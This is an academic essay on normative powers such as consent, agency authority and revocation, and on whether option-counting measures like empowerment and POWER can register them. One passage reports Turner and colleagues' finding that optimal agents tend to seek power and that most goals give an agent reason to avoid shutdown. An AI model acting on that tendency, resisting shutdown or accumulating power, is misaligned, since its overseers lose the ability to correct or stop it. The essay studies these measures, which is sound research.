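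In Hurtig's main example, a tattooist offers a man a large facial tattoo. The tattoo will be expensive, very painful, ugly and permanent, and it will cause his family and friends serious discomfort. He will enjoy it only briefly, and the tattooist will be slightly better off financially. The man knows all this and consents.

According to Laitinen, Hurtig argues that the man's consent can't be valid. To satisfy the knowledge condition, he must know both the facts and that the reasons against the tattoo far outweigh the reasons for it. If he doesn't know this, his consent is uninformed. If he does, he is acting against his own better judgment, and Hurtig thinks such weakness of will makes consent invalid. A person can therefore give valid consent only when the balance of reasons already supports the act, in which case the consent doesn't change anything.

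Laitinen replies that consent first changes particular reasons. Tattooing someone without his consent violates his bodily integrity and his autonomy, and each violation counts heavily against doing it. Consent removes both violations, but whether this changes what the tattooist ought to do overall depends on the other reasons. In the ugly tattoo example, enough reasons remain to make the tattoo a bad idea with or without consent.

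He then changes the example so that the tattoo is wonderful and would improve the man's life, and the tattooist offers it as a favour to a friend.

| | The man consents | The man does not consent |
|---|---|---|
| Ugly tattoo | The tattooist still ought not to do it | The tattooist ought not to do it, and has more reasons against it |
| Wonderful tattoo | The tattooist no longer has decisive reason against it | The tattooist ought not to do it |

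In the second row, consent makes the kind of difference that Hurtig denies. The man has good reasons to consent, he knows the facts and nobody is pressuring him, so Hurtig has no ground for calling his consent invalid. Hurtig's argument does not account for this case because it equates the man's reasons for consenting with the tattooist's reasons for going ahead. The man may have excellent reasons to consent, but until he does, the tattooist has a decisive reason not to tattoo his face.

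Laitinen also imagines several tattooists making equally good offers to a man who has reason to accept only one. If he picks one for no further reason, the others must not tattoo him. This seems right, and it is difficult to explain unless his choice itself affects what they may do.

One can also question Hurtig's knowledge condition. People regularly consent to things they suspect are foolish, and nobody thinks a hairdresser commits assault by giving a customer the bad haircut he insists on. If consent had to be wise to be valid, the power to consent would protect people's interests but not their choices.

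Stone's paper describes a world in which Hurtig's conclusion would be true. Its inhabitants are moral superbeings, who know every relevant fact, know what reason requires and always want to do it. If reason always gave a definite answer, one superbeing would never need another's consent, since both would already know whether the act was right. Stone argues that even a refusal would make no difference, because the superbeing who refused would recognize the mistake. She concludes that people need normative powers because they are not superbeings. Someone who shares Laitinen's view of bodily integrity could object that even superbeings might care who decides about their own faces.

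### Giving permission and giving power

When an owner lends her car to a neighbour, she gives him permission to drive it but no power to sell it. If he signs a sale form, she normally still owns the car. Authorizing an agent, by contrast, gives the agent power to change the principal's rights and duties. The American Law Institute defines agency as a relationship in which two people agree that one will act on the other's behalf and subject to her control.

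An agent has *actual authority* when, at the time he acts, he reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done to him that she wishes him to act as he does. The principal does not have to mention every detail. Open Casebook, a collection of free law textbooks, suggests that someone asked to repair a car's brakes would not need separate authorization to use a half-inch socket, but that the request hardly authorizes a laboratory to develop new braking technology.

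Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of a principal who tells a human agent to spend up to $100 on sending a document overnight so that it arrives by 10 a.m. One carrier charges $95 and the post office charges $75. The agent may choose the more expensive carrier if he has reason to worry about the post office, because he can reasonably interpret the instruction as leaving that choice to him. If he spends $150 and this exceeds his authority, he has to pay the extra $50 himself.

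A broker has *apparent authority* if a buyer reasonably believes that the owner has authorized him, and if that belief is traceable to something the owner said or did. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that actual authority depends on the agent's reasonable belief, and apparent authority on the third party's. Both beliefs must come from the principal's words or conduct, so a stranger can't acquire authority over the owner's car by printing business cards. The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, states that apparent agency can never arise solely from the supposed agent's own acts.

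In agency law, authority depends on what the person granting it communicates, not on her private state of mind. A car owner who secretly decides that a broker may sell her car hasn't yet given him authority to do so. He gets that authority when she tells him he may sell it, even if she secretly hopes he won't.

### A dealer who was not supposed to sell

*Carter v. Rowley* (1922), decided by the California Courts of Appeal, involved both kinds of authority. In June 1920 George Carter took his car to Robert McNabb, who sold second-hand cars in Los Angeles County. Carter wanted 575 dollars for himself. He told McNabb that if he found somebody willing to pay that, he should "bring him to me", and Carter would then sign whatever the sale required. McNabb put the car on his lot with the others. On 26 June he sold it to Rowley for 615 dollars and kept all the money. The court thought he had probably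 forged Carter's signature on the registration papers.

Carter sued to get the car back and lost. The court assumed that he had told McNabb only to look for a buyer, so McNabb had no actual authority to sell. But Carter knew McNabb's business and had left the car at premises with large signs advertising used cars for sale, so a buyer could reasonably conclude that McNabb was there to sell it. The court held that when one of two innocent people must bear a loss, it should be the one whose conduct gave the agent the appearance of authority.

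The court added that possession alone would not have been enough, even for a dealer in the same kind of goods. It distinguished an earlier case in which an owner had left a ring with a man who then sold it. The buyer in that case had heard that the man had no authority. Carter argued that Rowley should have been suspicious too, because he knew that the registration certificate still lacked Carter's signature. The court disagreed, because Rowley could infer from the missing signature that the car was Carter's, which he already knew, but not that McNabb had no authority to sell it.

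In Hohfeld's terms, McNabb had a power to end Carter's ownership but no permission to use it. An agent has a duty to his principal to act only within his actual authority, so McNabb wronged Carter by selling the car, even though the sale was valid.

It is less clear that Carter exercised a normative power. He changed McNabb's legal position by leaving the car on the lot, but he had tried to keep the final decision for himself. On Raz's test, leaving the car there looks more like moving house than signing a will, because the court gave it that effect to protect buyers, not to help owners authorize sales. So a person can give someone a normative power without exercising one.

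American sales law, in the version the Florida Senate publishes, now has a broader rule for dealers. If an owner entrusts something to a merchant who trades in such things, the merchant gains the power to transfer all the owner's rights in it to a customer who buys it in the ordinary course of business. Any delivery counts as entrusting, whatever conditions the owner and the merchant agreed on. Under this wording, an owner who left her car with a used-car dealer just to have the brakes repaired could lose it if the dealer sold it to such a customer.

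English law also protects people who buy from such dealers, if they act in good faith and don't know that the dealer lacks authority. The Court of Appeal's *Summers v Havard* (2011) concerns a failing car dealership in Wales that sold cars for two traders, Summers and Havard. The dealership raised cash by selling some of Summers's cars to Havard cheaply, without Summers's authority. Havard admitted he had known that the man who ran it was "up to skulduggery". The trial judge found that Havard had deliberately avoided asking questions about 33 of the cars, and ordered him to pay Summers £120,740 plus interest.

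If the dealership had sold the same cars to an ordinary customer who suspected nothing, that customer would have had a much better chance of keeping them. A dealer's power to sell can therefore depend on what the buyer knows, even when the dealer's keys, premises and paperwork are the same.

### Who can authorize, and who can act

The principal must be capable of doing the act validly herself, so an owner can't avoid the rules about capacity by appointing somebody else. The American Law Institute applies this test when the agent acts. Almost anybody can be an agent with the power to change another person's legal relations, including someone who could not bind himself in the same way. The boy of fourteen who is too young to make a will could sell the car for its adult owner, though his age might limit what he himself owed to her or the buyer. Some acts can't be delegated, such as taking a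 driving test.

For some contracts, the law also requires the principal to sign a document showing that the agent had authority. Without one, the principal is usually not bound, though a buyer who changed his plans because he relied on what she said may still be able to hold her to the deal.

### Revoking and passing on authority

A principal can end an agent's actual authority by telling him so, even if she had agreed not to. Suppose a car owner signs a contract under which only her broker may sell the car for three months, but calls him after one month to cancel. He immediately loses his actual authority. She may have broken the contract and owe him compensation, but she had the power to revoke his authority even without permission to do so.

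Revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. If the owner posts a letter of revocation on Monday and the broker sells the car on Tuesday, before the letter arrives, the broker still has actual authority for the sale. The American Law Institute applies the same rule when a principal dies. A broker who has not heard of the owner's death can make a sale that binds her estate.

Even after the broker has read the letter, he may still have apparent authority. A buyer who heard the owner call him her agent last week has no reason to think that anything has changed. His apparent authority lasts until the buyer can no longer reasonably believe he has authority, so a careful owner tells the buyer as well. Under New South Wales' *Factors (Mercantile Agents) Act 1923*, a commercial agent who still has the goods after his authority ends can also make a valid sale to a buyer who has no notice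 that it has ended. The owner would therefore do well to collect the car and its papers.

Some powers are meant to last even if the person who granted them changes her mind. If a car owner borrows money and gives the lender a power to sell the car if she doesn't repay, she normally can't revoke the power, because it exists to protect the lender. It can also survive her death or loss of mental capacity. It ends when she repays the debt.

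An agent can pass on authority only if he has authority to do so. Suppose the broker goes on holiday and asks a colleague to sell the car. If the owner allowed the broker to appoint others, or led the colleague's customers to believe that she had, the colleague can make a sale that binds her. Otherwise the broker cannot give the colleague that power, whatever he writes in his instructions. A validly appointed colleague is an agent of both the broker and the owner, and the broker is responsible to the owner for what the colleague does. Someone the owner has never met can then sell her car, because she gave the broker a power to create further powers.

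## What option-counting measures compute and why norms do not enter

A car owner can authorize a broker, and the broker can appoint a colleague, without anybody touching the car. The formulas for measuring power help explain why such acts leave an agent's score unchanged. Most current measures descend from two formulas, one for empowerment, which dates from 2005, and one for POWER, which the computer scientist Alexander Turner and others developed from 2019 onwards.

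### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, looked for a quantity that any animal or robot could usefully try to increase, whatever its body and surroundings. A bacterium benefits from more sugar, a chimpanzee from higher rank and a person from more money, and they thought that all three provide more options. Players of the board game Othello had similarly found that it helps to have many moves available.

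Counting an agent's actions is a poor way to count its options, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have different results on different occasions. Klyubin and colleagues therefore used information theory, the mathematics of sending messages. They treat the agent as a sender, its actions as the signal it transmits, and the later readings of its sensors as the signal that arrives. The mutual information between the two is the average number of bits that the reading reveals about the action:

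I(*A*; *S*) = Σ p(*a*) p(*s* | *a*) log₂ [ p(*s* | *a*) / p(*s*) ]

*A* is the agent's action, or its sequence of actions over *n* steps, and *S* is the sensor reading at the end of those steps. The agent chooses action *a* with probability p(*a*). The environment produces reading *s* with probability p(*s* | *a*), and p(*s*) is the overall probability of that reading. The sum covers every pair of action and reading.

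Empowerment is the largest value this expression can take:

Empowerment = max I(*A*; *S*), over all possible choices of p(*a*)

Engineers call this maximum the capacity of the channel from *A* to *S*. The environment fixes p(*s* | *a*), and only p(*a*) varies. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in their introduction to the subject, *Empowerment*, that the probabilities that produce the maximum need not match the agent's behaviour. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues likewise describe the maximization as a way to score a state, not a model of what a person will do in it. The scrapyard therefore adds to a broker's score even if he is honest and would never take a client's car there.

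### The broker's 1.58 bits

To calculate the broker's empowerment, suppose that he acts once and the sensor records only where the car ends up. He can leave it in the garage, drive it to the buyer or drive it to the scrapyard, and each choice is certain to succeed. So p(*s* | *a*) is 1 when the place matches the choice and 0 otherwise. Each place is then as probable as the choice that leads to it, and the formula reduces to the sum of p(*a*) × log₂ [1 / p(*a*)] over the three choices.

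This sum is largest when the three choices are equally likely. Each then contributes 1/3 × log₂ 3, so the total is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the broker always left the car in the garage, the sum would be zero, because the car's location would reveal nothing new about his choice. Likewise, the maximum is log₂ *N* for any agent that can reliably bring about *N* different outcomes. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains empowerment as reflecting how many distinct states an agent can reliably steer the world into.

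Suppose a faulty navigation system takes the broker to the buyer or the scrapyard at random whenever he sets off. The car can still end up in three places, but he can reliably control only whether it leaves the garage, so his empowerment falls to 1 bit.

The score also depends on what the sensor registers. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. It differs only if the sensor registers the hands as well as which page is open. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) represents this choice in the formula as a matrix that selects which parts of the future state count. If the scrapyard had a hundred numbered bays and the sensor registered the bay numbers, the broker could bring about 102 outcomes and would score 6.67 bits.

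The table shows what happens to his score, with the original sensor, after three different events.

| Event | Change in the normative situation | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner authorizes the broker to sell the car to the buyer | The broker gains a permission and a power | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| The broker promises the buyer not to scrap the car | The broker gains a duty to the buyer, who gains a claim | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
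| The owner quietly takes back the keys | None: the broker is still authorized and still bound by his promise | 1.58 bits | 0 bits |

The broker already had a duty to the owner not to scrap the car, but after his promise he would also wrong the buyer by scrapping it. Neither the authorization nor the promise changes any p(*s* | *a*), since driving the car to the scrapyard still gets it there. Empowerment depends only on those probabilities, so it stays the same.

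The owner's call is also a physical event, and a better sensor could register it, but the measure would still not distinguish her call from a stranger's. If the sensor recorded whether the broker's phone had rung, the owner could bring about two outcomes, a call or no call, and would score 1 bit. So would anyone else who had the broker's number. Klyubin and colleagues accept this feature of their measure, noting that an agent able to produce a flash in the dark and see it gains empowerment whether or not the flash is useful for anything.

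### POWER

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) tests the suspicion that highly capable agents would seek power whatever their goals. It defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and represents a goal by a reward function *R*, which assigns a number to every state. At every step, the agent receives the number for its current state. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

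Let *V*(*R*, *s*, γ) be the total discounted reward of an agent that starts in state *s* and acts as well as possible for the goal *R*. Averaging *V* over many reward functions would give a rough measure of power, but Turner and colleagues saw two defects in it. It includes the reward for the state the agent starts in, which the agent can't influence, and it tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1. They correct both:

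POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [ *V*(*R*, *s*, γ) − *R*(*s*) ]

The average is over reward functions drawn from a probability distribution. A common choice is to draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

Suppose one draw assigns rewards of 0.2 to the garage, 0.9 to the buyer's drive and 0.4 to the scrapyard, and let γ be 0.5. The broker starts with the car in the garage, and his best plan is to drive it to the buyer and leave it there. He receives 0.2 first and 0.9 at every later step. The later rewards add up to 0.9 after discounting, so *V* is 1.1. Subtracting the initial 0.2 and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ, which is 1, gives this draw's contribution of 0.9, the reward at the best place he can reach. Over many draws, the highest of the three rewards averages 3/4, which is the broker's POWER.

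The owner has no keys, so she gets whatever number the garage receives. That number averages 1/2, so her POWER is 1/2, the lowest score possible under this distribution. Turner and colleagues report 1/2 for a state the agent cannot leave and 2/3 for one that offers a permanent choice between two places.

The owner's telephone call changes none of these results. The reward functions assign numbers to places, so the best plan for each is the same after the call. Some of these plans scrap the car against her wishes. POWER includes them because *V* is calculated from the best possible behaviour for each goal, and no term in the formula lowers the value of a plan that breaches a duty.

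Changing the distribution of reward functions changes a state's POWER. If the only function in the distribution rewarded having the car at the scrapyard, the scrapyard would have the highest possible POWER, even if a crusher had already flattened the car. Turner and colleagues respond by comparing states across every way of reassigning rewards among states. If one state offers everything another offers and more, it has higher POWER under most of these reassignments. They use a similar argument to prove that, in many environments, most goals give an agent reason to avoid shutdown.

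Turner and colleagues also argue that POWER is a better measure than empowerment, which requires an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead. In one of their examples, empowerment rises and falls depending on whether that number is odd or even. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's doctoral dissertation (2022), repeats the judgment more cautiously and extends the results on power-seeking to agents that do not act optimally. POWER itself assumes optimal behaviour, so it counts winning the lottery among the options of anyone who can afford a ticket, because that person could in principle pick the right numbers, even though nobody knows what they are. Turner and colleagues suggest relaxing the assumption for this reason.

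Both founding papers use money to explain their measures. Klyubin and colleagues say that more money means more options, and Turner and colleagues cite the saying that money is power. But a banknote gives a shopper options only because sellers accept it, and neither formula has a term for acceptance. A model can include the shopper's options if its rule for moving between states makes a baker hand over a loaf whenever somebody pays. The baker's acceptance of money then appears in the model as a physical regularity, like a car moving when somebody drives it.

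### How later measures differ

Klyubin and colleagues mostly counted sensor readings at a single moment, whereas Ruiz-Serra and colleagues later counted whole sequences of states and let the person adjust her actions as she goes. Suppose the broker has two steps instead of one and can move the car again from anywhere except the scrapyard, where it is crushed. The car can still end up in only three places, but there are seven possible sequences: three that begin with leaving it in the garage, three that begin at the buyer's, and one that begins at the scrapyard. His score on this version is log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits.

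Other measures count only outcomes that somebody might want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a robot that can give a person one of two control panels. One panel has seven switches that affect nothing she cares about, and the other lets her attain any of four goals. With the first panel, she can flip one switch or none at each of three steps, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 sequences, or 9 bits. The second panel gives only 13 distinguishable sequences, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximized her empowerment would therefore give her the first panel, even though its switches are useless to her.

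Heitzig and Potham avoid this by starting from a list of goals. For each goal *g*, they estimate the probability *C*(*g*) that a person would attain it if she were pursuing it, with a discount for delay. They base the estimate on a model of how she would really behave, so the lottery ticket causes no trouble. Her individual power is

log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^ζ

where the sum covers all the goals on the list. The exponent ζ (zeta) has to be greater than 1, because Heitzig and Potham require the measure to prefer reliable success to uncertain success. With three goals and certain success, the broker again scores log₂ 3. If the car starts only half the time and he has one attempt, he can keep it in the garage for certain but has only an even chance of attaining either of the other goals. With ζ = 2, the sum is 1 + 1/4 + 1/4, and his score falls to 0.58 bits.

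These measures can rank situations differently. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each and ranked the states by empowerment and by a quantity derived from individual power. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They chose environments in which every outcome was a possible goal, so the rankings could easily differ more in other environments.

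*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* criticizes POWER for depending on an assumed distribution of goals. It proposes measuring a person's power by what she can guarantee for each possible goal if an adviser who influences her behaviour does his worst. If we extend this idea to the car, the owner can guarantee nothing about where it ends up, before or after the call, because the broker at his worst ignores his duties.

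The same paper gives a general reason why authorizations and promises don't affect such scores. It describes each situation by the set of futures an agent could produce, where a future records how much time the agent spends in each state and what it does there. One situation gives at least as much power as another if its set includes every future in the other's. According to the paper, POWER and empowerment both respect this order, meaning that adding futures never lowers the score. Two situations with the same set of futures must therefore score equally on any measure that respects the order. If the states record only places and keys, the broker has the same set of futures before and after the call, and so the same score. This argument may not apply to Heitzig and Potham's measure, because their model of how people behave includes social norms, as did the model in *Model-Based Soft Maximization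 of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier version of their work.

### A model with two layers

The car example involves one broker and two or three changes in norms. Marino and colleagues prove a result for any process they can describe in two layers, one for what agents can do and the other for their powers and duties.

The layer for abilities is a *Petri net*, a diagram engineers use for processes whose steps can happen in varying order. It contains *places*, which hold tokens, and *transitions*, which represent actions. An action is possible when the places leading into it hold enough tokens. Performing it removes some tokens and may add others elsewhere. The arrangement of tokens at a given moment, called a *marking*, represents the world state. Marino and colleagues assign each action to the agents capable of performing it. An agent can perform an action at a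 marking if the action is assigned to that agent and the tokens it needs are there.

The layer for norms lists the powers and duties in force, which together make up the institutional state. A *policy* updates the list. It is a set of rules, each of which starts or ends a particular power or duty when somebody performs a particular action. If *I* is the current list, the list after an action is

(*I* without the positions that the action ends) plus the positions that the action starts

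Their example of the insolvent broker is loosely based on a real dispute over a collection of Star Wars Lego. In its simplified version of the law, the broker's creditor may seize the goods once the broker is bankrupt. At the start, the owner has powers to instruct the broker and to end the arrangement, the broker has a power to sell, and the creditor has a power to make the broker bankrupt.

| Action | Who can perform it | What starts | What ends |
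|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | Owner | The broker's duty to sell | The owner's power to instruct |
| Sell | Broker | Nothing | The broker's duty to sell |
| Terminate | Owner | Nothing | The broker's power to sell and the owner's power to terminate |
| Bankrupt | Creditor | The creditor's power to seize | The broker's power to sell and the creditor's power to bankrupt |
| Seize | Creditor | Nothing | The creditor's power to seize |

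### Why abilities do not depend on the policy

The lemma is that agents can reach exactly the same markings with the policy in place as in the Petri net alone. So what each agent can do at each of those markings is the same under every policy. The proof has four steps.

1. Take any sequence of actions that can occur with the policy in place. By definition, each action in it must be possible in the Petri net. If we delete the lists of powers and duties, what remains is a possible sequence in the net alone.
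2. Now take any sequence that can occur in the net alone. Write down the initial list of powers and duties, and update it after each action according to the policy. The update always produces some list and never forbids the next action, so the same sequence can occur with the policy in place.
3. The two sets of sequences therefore match, and so do the markings they lead to.
4. Whether an agent can perform an action depends only on the net, the marking and the assignment of actions to agents. None of these mentions the policy, so abilities are the same whatever the policy is.

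If a modeller replaced the policy with one that never gives the broker any power to sell, or one that gives him a duty to burn the goods, every agent would keep the same abilities. Any score that depends only on markings and abilities would also stay the same.

### The bankrupt broker

The model keeps the layers separate, so it can represent cases in which they don't match. Marino and colleagues call an ability *illegitimate* if an agent can perform an action but has no power that covers it. A power is *ungrounded* if its holder has no way to exercise it, now or later. The table follows the broker through several sequences of events.

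| What has happened so far | Able to sell? | Power to sell? | Duty to sell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner has left the goods with him | No | Yes | No |
| The owner has instructed him | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The owner has instructed him and he has sold the goods | No | Yes, but ungrounded | No |
| The owner has instructed him and he has gone bankrupt | Yes, but illegitimately | No | Yes |
| The owner has instructed him, he has gone bankrupt and the creditor has seized the goods | No | No | Yes, but ungrounded |

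In the first row, the broker has a power he can't use yet, but it is grounded because the owner may still instruct him. The owner stranded on a mountain with nothing to write with is in a similar position if she will eventually get down. After the sale, the broker's power to sell is useless because the goods are gone, but no rule has ended it. A model that recorded only abilities could not distinguish a bankrupt broker who still has the goods from a solvent one.

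The two mismatches need different remedies. A new rule that ends the power when the goods are sold is enough to remove the ungrounded power. But the lemma implies that no rule can take away the bankrupt broker's ability to sell, so someone has to change the process itself, for example by collecting the goods. Giving the broker the power to sell would also remove the mismatch, but Marino and colleagues reject such repairs unless there is an independent reason to authorize the sale.

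### What the lemma supports

The lemma supports the first premise of the argument about option-counting measures, that normative powers change rights and duties without changing what is physically possible. Empowerment and POWER don't appear in the lemma, so the second premise, that these measures depend only on what is physically possible, rests on their formulas.

The support for the first premise has a gap, because the policy's rules apply to an action whether or not the person performing it has the relevant power. If the bankrupt broker sells the goods, the model ends his duty to sell, just as it would have before the bankruptcy. Marino and colleagues note that they do not determine whether an act without power has its intended institutional effect, so the model doesn't settle whether the buyer owns the goods. For Hohfeld, whether the buyer comes to own them was the whole difference between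 a broker with a power to sell and a passer-by who signs the same form. A power in this model is closer to a label marking an action as authorized. The lemma is still true, because it concerns only abilities, but we can't use the model to work out what a person achieves by exercising a power.

The lemma also leaves open which facts belong in which layer. In the consignment example, the broker can't sell until the owner instructs him, because the Petri net requires a token that only her instruction produces. If everyone else stays idle, he has one possible outcome before the instruction and two after it, so his empowerment over one step rises from 0 to 1 bit. The owner's call about the car had no such effect. The lemma still holds, because the change comes from the net and would occur under any policy. But the tokens for the instruction and for the broker's mandate look a lot like normative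 facts that the modellers have placed among the physical ones. One could read them physically, for example by supposing the broker doesn't know where to send the goods until the owner tells him. Without a reading like that, the example gives the owner's words a physical effect they often lack.

The result therefore depends on norms not changing which physical actions are available. Suppose the owner's car opens only for people she has authorized through an app. When she authorizes the broker, one tap on her phone both gives him the power to sell the car and unlocks it for him. Before the tap he can only leave the car in the garage, and afterwards he can take it to any of the three places, so his score rises from 0 to 1.58 bits. To represent this car, the Petri net would have to check the list of powers before allowing an action. The second step of the proof would then fail, because a sequence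 that is possible in the net alone could include the car being driven by someone who is not authorized to open it.

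## Measures that include commitments, norms and voting rules

Few cars unlock only for authorized drivers, but a modeller can make the broker's authority affect the empowerment score without such a car. Empowerment counts the outcomes that the model distinguishes, and the modeller can distinguish outcomes by who owns the car. The score then depends on the law of sale as well as on physical facts about keys and roads. The argument's second premise, that option-counting measures depend only on what is physically possible, is therefore false for such a model.

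### Adding ownership to the state

Suppose a state records both where the car is and who owns it. In a single step, the broker chooses where to leave the car and whether to sign a form selling it to the buyer. The rule that determines the next state now includes some law. The broker's signature makes the buyer the owner if the broker has the power to sell the car, and otherwise has no effect.

Without authority to sell the car, the broker can leave it in any of three places, but it still belongs to the original owner, so he can bring about three outcomes. With authority, he can also choose whether to sell it, which makes six outcomes. His empowerment rises from log₂ 3 to log₂ 6, or from 1.58 to 2.58 bits, and the additional bit is his choice of whether to sell. If the modeller draws a random reward for each combination of place and owner, the broker's POWER also rises, from 3/4 to 6/7.

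The model also distinguishes the owner's telephone call from a stranger's. When the sensor recorded only whether the broker's phone had rung, anyone who had his number scored 1 bit. If the state instead records whether the broker has authority, the owner scores 1 bit, because she can choose whether to authorize him by calling, and a stranger scores zero, because his call authorizes nothing. This is consistent with the lemma of Marino and colleagues that abilities are the same whatever the norms, because the broker could always sign the form and authority changes only the effect of his signature.

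Van Binsbergen and colleagues describe eFLINT, a programming language for models like this. A state in eFLINT is a set of facts that can include roles and duties as well as physical circumstances. Their running example is an auction. If a bidder raises a hand while an object is on display, the program treats this physical act as placing a bid too. When the auctioneer ends the bidding, the highest bidder acquires a duty to pay.

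In eFLINT, conditions on a physical act determine who is able to perform it, while conditions on an institutional act, such as placing a bid, determine who is permitted to perform it. An institutional act that breaks these conditions is a violation but still takes effect, unless the programmer has put a further condition on the effect. To model the car, a programmer could make having the keys a condition of driving it, the owner's permission a condition of selling it, and the broker's power a condition of the transfer of ownership.

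### A forbidden sale that works

When the state includes ownership, the broker's score reflects his power to sell but not whether he has permission. If the owner has privately forbidden him to sell and he has only apparent authority, he can normally still make a sale that binds her. He can therefore bring about six outcomes and scores 2.58 bits, the same as if she had wanted him to sell.

To separate the honest sale from the forbidden one, the modeller has to count only the outcomes that the broker is permitted to bring about. In the table, an authorized broker may either leave the car unsold in the garage or sell it and deliver it to the buyer. Recording breaches in the state would not help, because each of the six outcomes either involves a breach or does not, and labelling them would still leave six.

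| The broker's position | Counting places | Counting places and owners | Counting only permitted combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authority | 3 outcomes, 1.58 bits | 3 outcomes, 1.58 bits | 1 outcome, 0 bits |
| Actual authority to sell to the buyer | 3 outcomes, 1.58 bits | 6 outcomes, 2.58 bits | 2 outcomes, 1 bit |
| Apparent authority, with the sale forbidden | 3 outcomes, 1.58 bits | 6 outcomes, 2.58 bits | 1 outcome, 0 bits |

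The right column depends on the purpose. The count of six includes everything the broker could do to the owner, so it suits someone worried that he is dishonest. The permitted combinations are better for judging how much freedom the owner has given him.

The modeller also has to decide how much of the normative situation to record. Suppose the broker could make any of ten trivial promises to the buyer, such as to wave when he drives past. If the state recorded each promise separately, he could choose among 2¹⁰ combinations, which would add 10 bits to his score, whereas the authority to sell a car adds only one. Anyone who can speak could gain the same 10 bits. The scrapyard with a hundred numbered bays raised the same problem for physical states, but promises take up no space, so people can make as many as they have time for.

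A list of goals partly solves this problem. Heitzig and Potham require only that every state belong to at least one goal, so a single goal can cover all the states in which the buyer owns the car, whatever else anyone has promised. They acknowledge that a list can still distort the score if it divides some goals more finely than others.

Option-counting measures can include normative powers. They do so when the modeller writes the relevant rule into the model and records the rights or obligations it changes. They leave out these powers in models whose states record only physical facts.

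### A promise as a duty or as a missing action

A broker has the keys and promises not to scrap the car. If the modeller treats the promise as a duty that the broker can break, the broker can still reach all three places and his score stays at 1.58 bits. If the modeller instead removes the drive to the scrapyard from the broker's list of actions, only two places remain and his score falls to 1 bit.

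The first version fits the law, under which people can break promises and sometimes have to pay compensation. The second fits a broker whom everybody can trust completely, or one whose car has a device that stops the engine near the scrapyard. But removing the action makes the promise work like a physical restraint, such as the rope around Ulysses, so the model cannot represent a breach or the complaint and compensation that would follow.

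Both versions leave out why the broker might have promised. Suppose the owner still has the keys and will hand them over only to someone who has promised not to scrap the car. If the broker can't make promises, the car stays in the garage and his score is zero. If he can, he promises first and then drives, and over those two steps he can reach two places if the promise removes an action, or three if he can break it. The ability to promise therefore adds 1 bit or 1.58 bits to his score, respectively, although the promise itself only adds a duty or removes an option.

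The broker gets the extra 0.58 bits because he can scrap the car, and he can do that only because the owner lent him her keys after he promised not to. Both results also depend on a prediction about the owner, since the promise would add nothing if she would lend him the keys without it.

### Commitments that help somebody plan

Predictions about people are central to Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power. They want an AI system, which they call the robot, to increase the power of the people around it and to have a reason to make commitments without a separate instruction to do so. They published the theory in August 2025 as *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, and a revised version in August 2026.

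In the 2025 version, the state includes the robot's history of commitments, so two situations that differ only in what the robot has committed itself to are different states. A commitment also limits which actions the robot can choose later. When a person in the model considers what to do, she cautiously assumes that the robot will respond with the worst action for her that its commitments still allow. Heitzig and Potham say that they don't intend this as a realistic picture of people. The assumption gives the robot a reason to commit, because ruling out an action can improve her worst case but never worsen it, and the robot doesn't have to guess what she wants.

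They illustrate this with two buttons. A person wants the robot to do either task A or task B, and the robot doesn't know which. It can simply do one of the tasks, commit itself to doing A if she presses the first button and B if she presses the second, or follow that same plan without telling her. Her power is again log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^ζ, here with ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favour.

| What the robot does | Her chance of getting A if she wants A | Her chance of getting B if she wants B | Her power |
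|---|---|---|---|
| Does A at once | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Commits itself to the plan | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Follows the same plan secretly | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 bit |

In the last row, both buttons look equally bad to her, so in the model she picks one at random. Each button does the same thing in both of the last two rows, and she can press either one. The commitment raises her score by 2 bits because she then knows which one to press.

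The result depends on how well she uses the information. If she presses the correct button 90 per cent of the time, the commitment gives her 0.70 bits. If she is right less than about 71 per cent of the time, she scores below zero and would have more power by this measure if the robot did one of the tasks without waiting for her choice. Her caution makes no difference in this example. Heitzig and Potham (2025) note that she would also choose at random if she treated the robot's two responses as equally likely.

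In 2026, Heitzig and Potham drop the general assumption of caution. Instead they prove a result about one perfectly rational person who treats anything the robot has not ruled out as possible, and whose goals don't concern whether the robot makes commitments. If the robot can commit itself at the start to any complete plan, and always takes the action with the highest score, it does best by committing to the plan it would have followed anyway.

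1. Take the plan that the robot would follow if it made no commitment.
2. Suppose that it commits itself to this plan. It behaves as it would have done, so whatever the person could have achieved before, she can achieve now by acting in the same way.
3. She now knows the plan, so for each of her possible goals she can choose the best response to it. Her chance of attaining each goal is at least as high as before, and usually higher.
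4. A commitment to any other plan has no advantage, because the robot already preferred this one.

They observe that a robot maximizing empowerment in the older sense would have no reason to make commitments, because that measure does not include what people believe.

Unlike a promise, which creates a duty that somebody can break, Heitzig and Potham's commitments are *binding* in the sense that the robot can no longer do anything else. The person would have the same 1 bit if an electrician had wired the first button to task A and the second to task B, and had labelled them. She has no claim against the robot that she could waive, and it can't wrong her by failing to perform.

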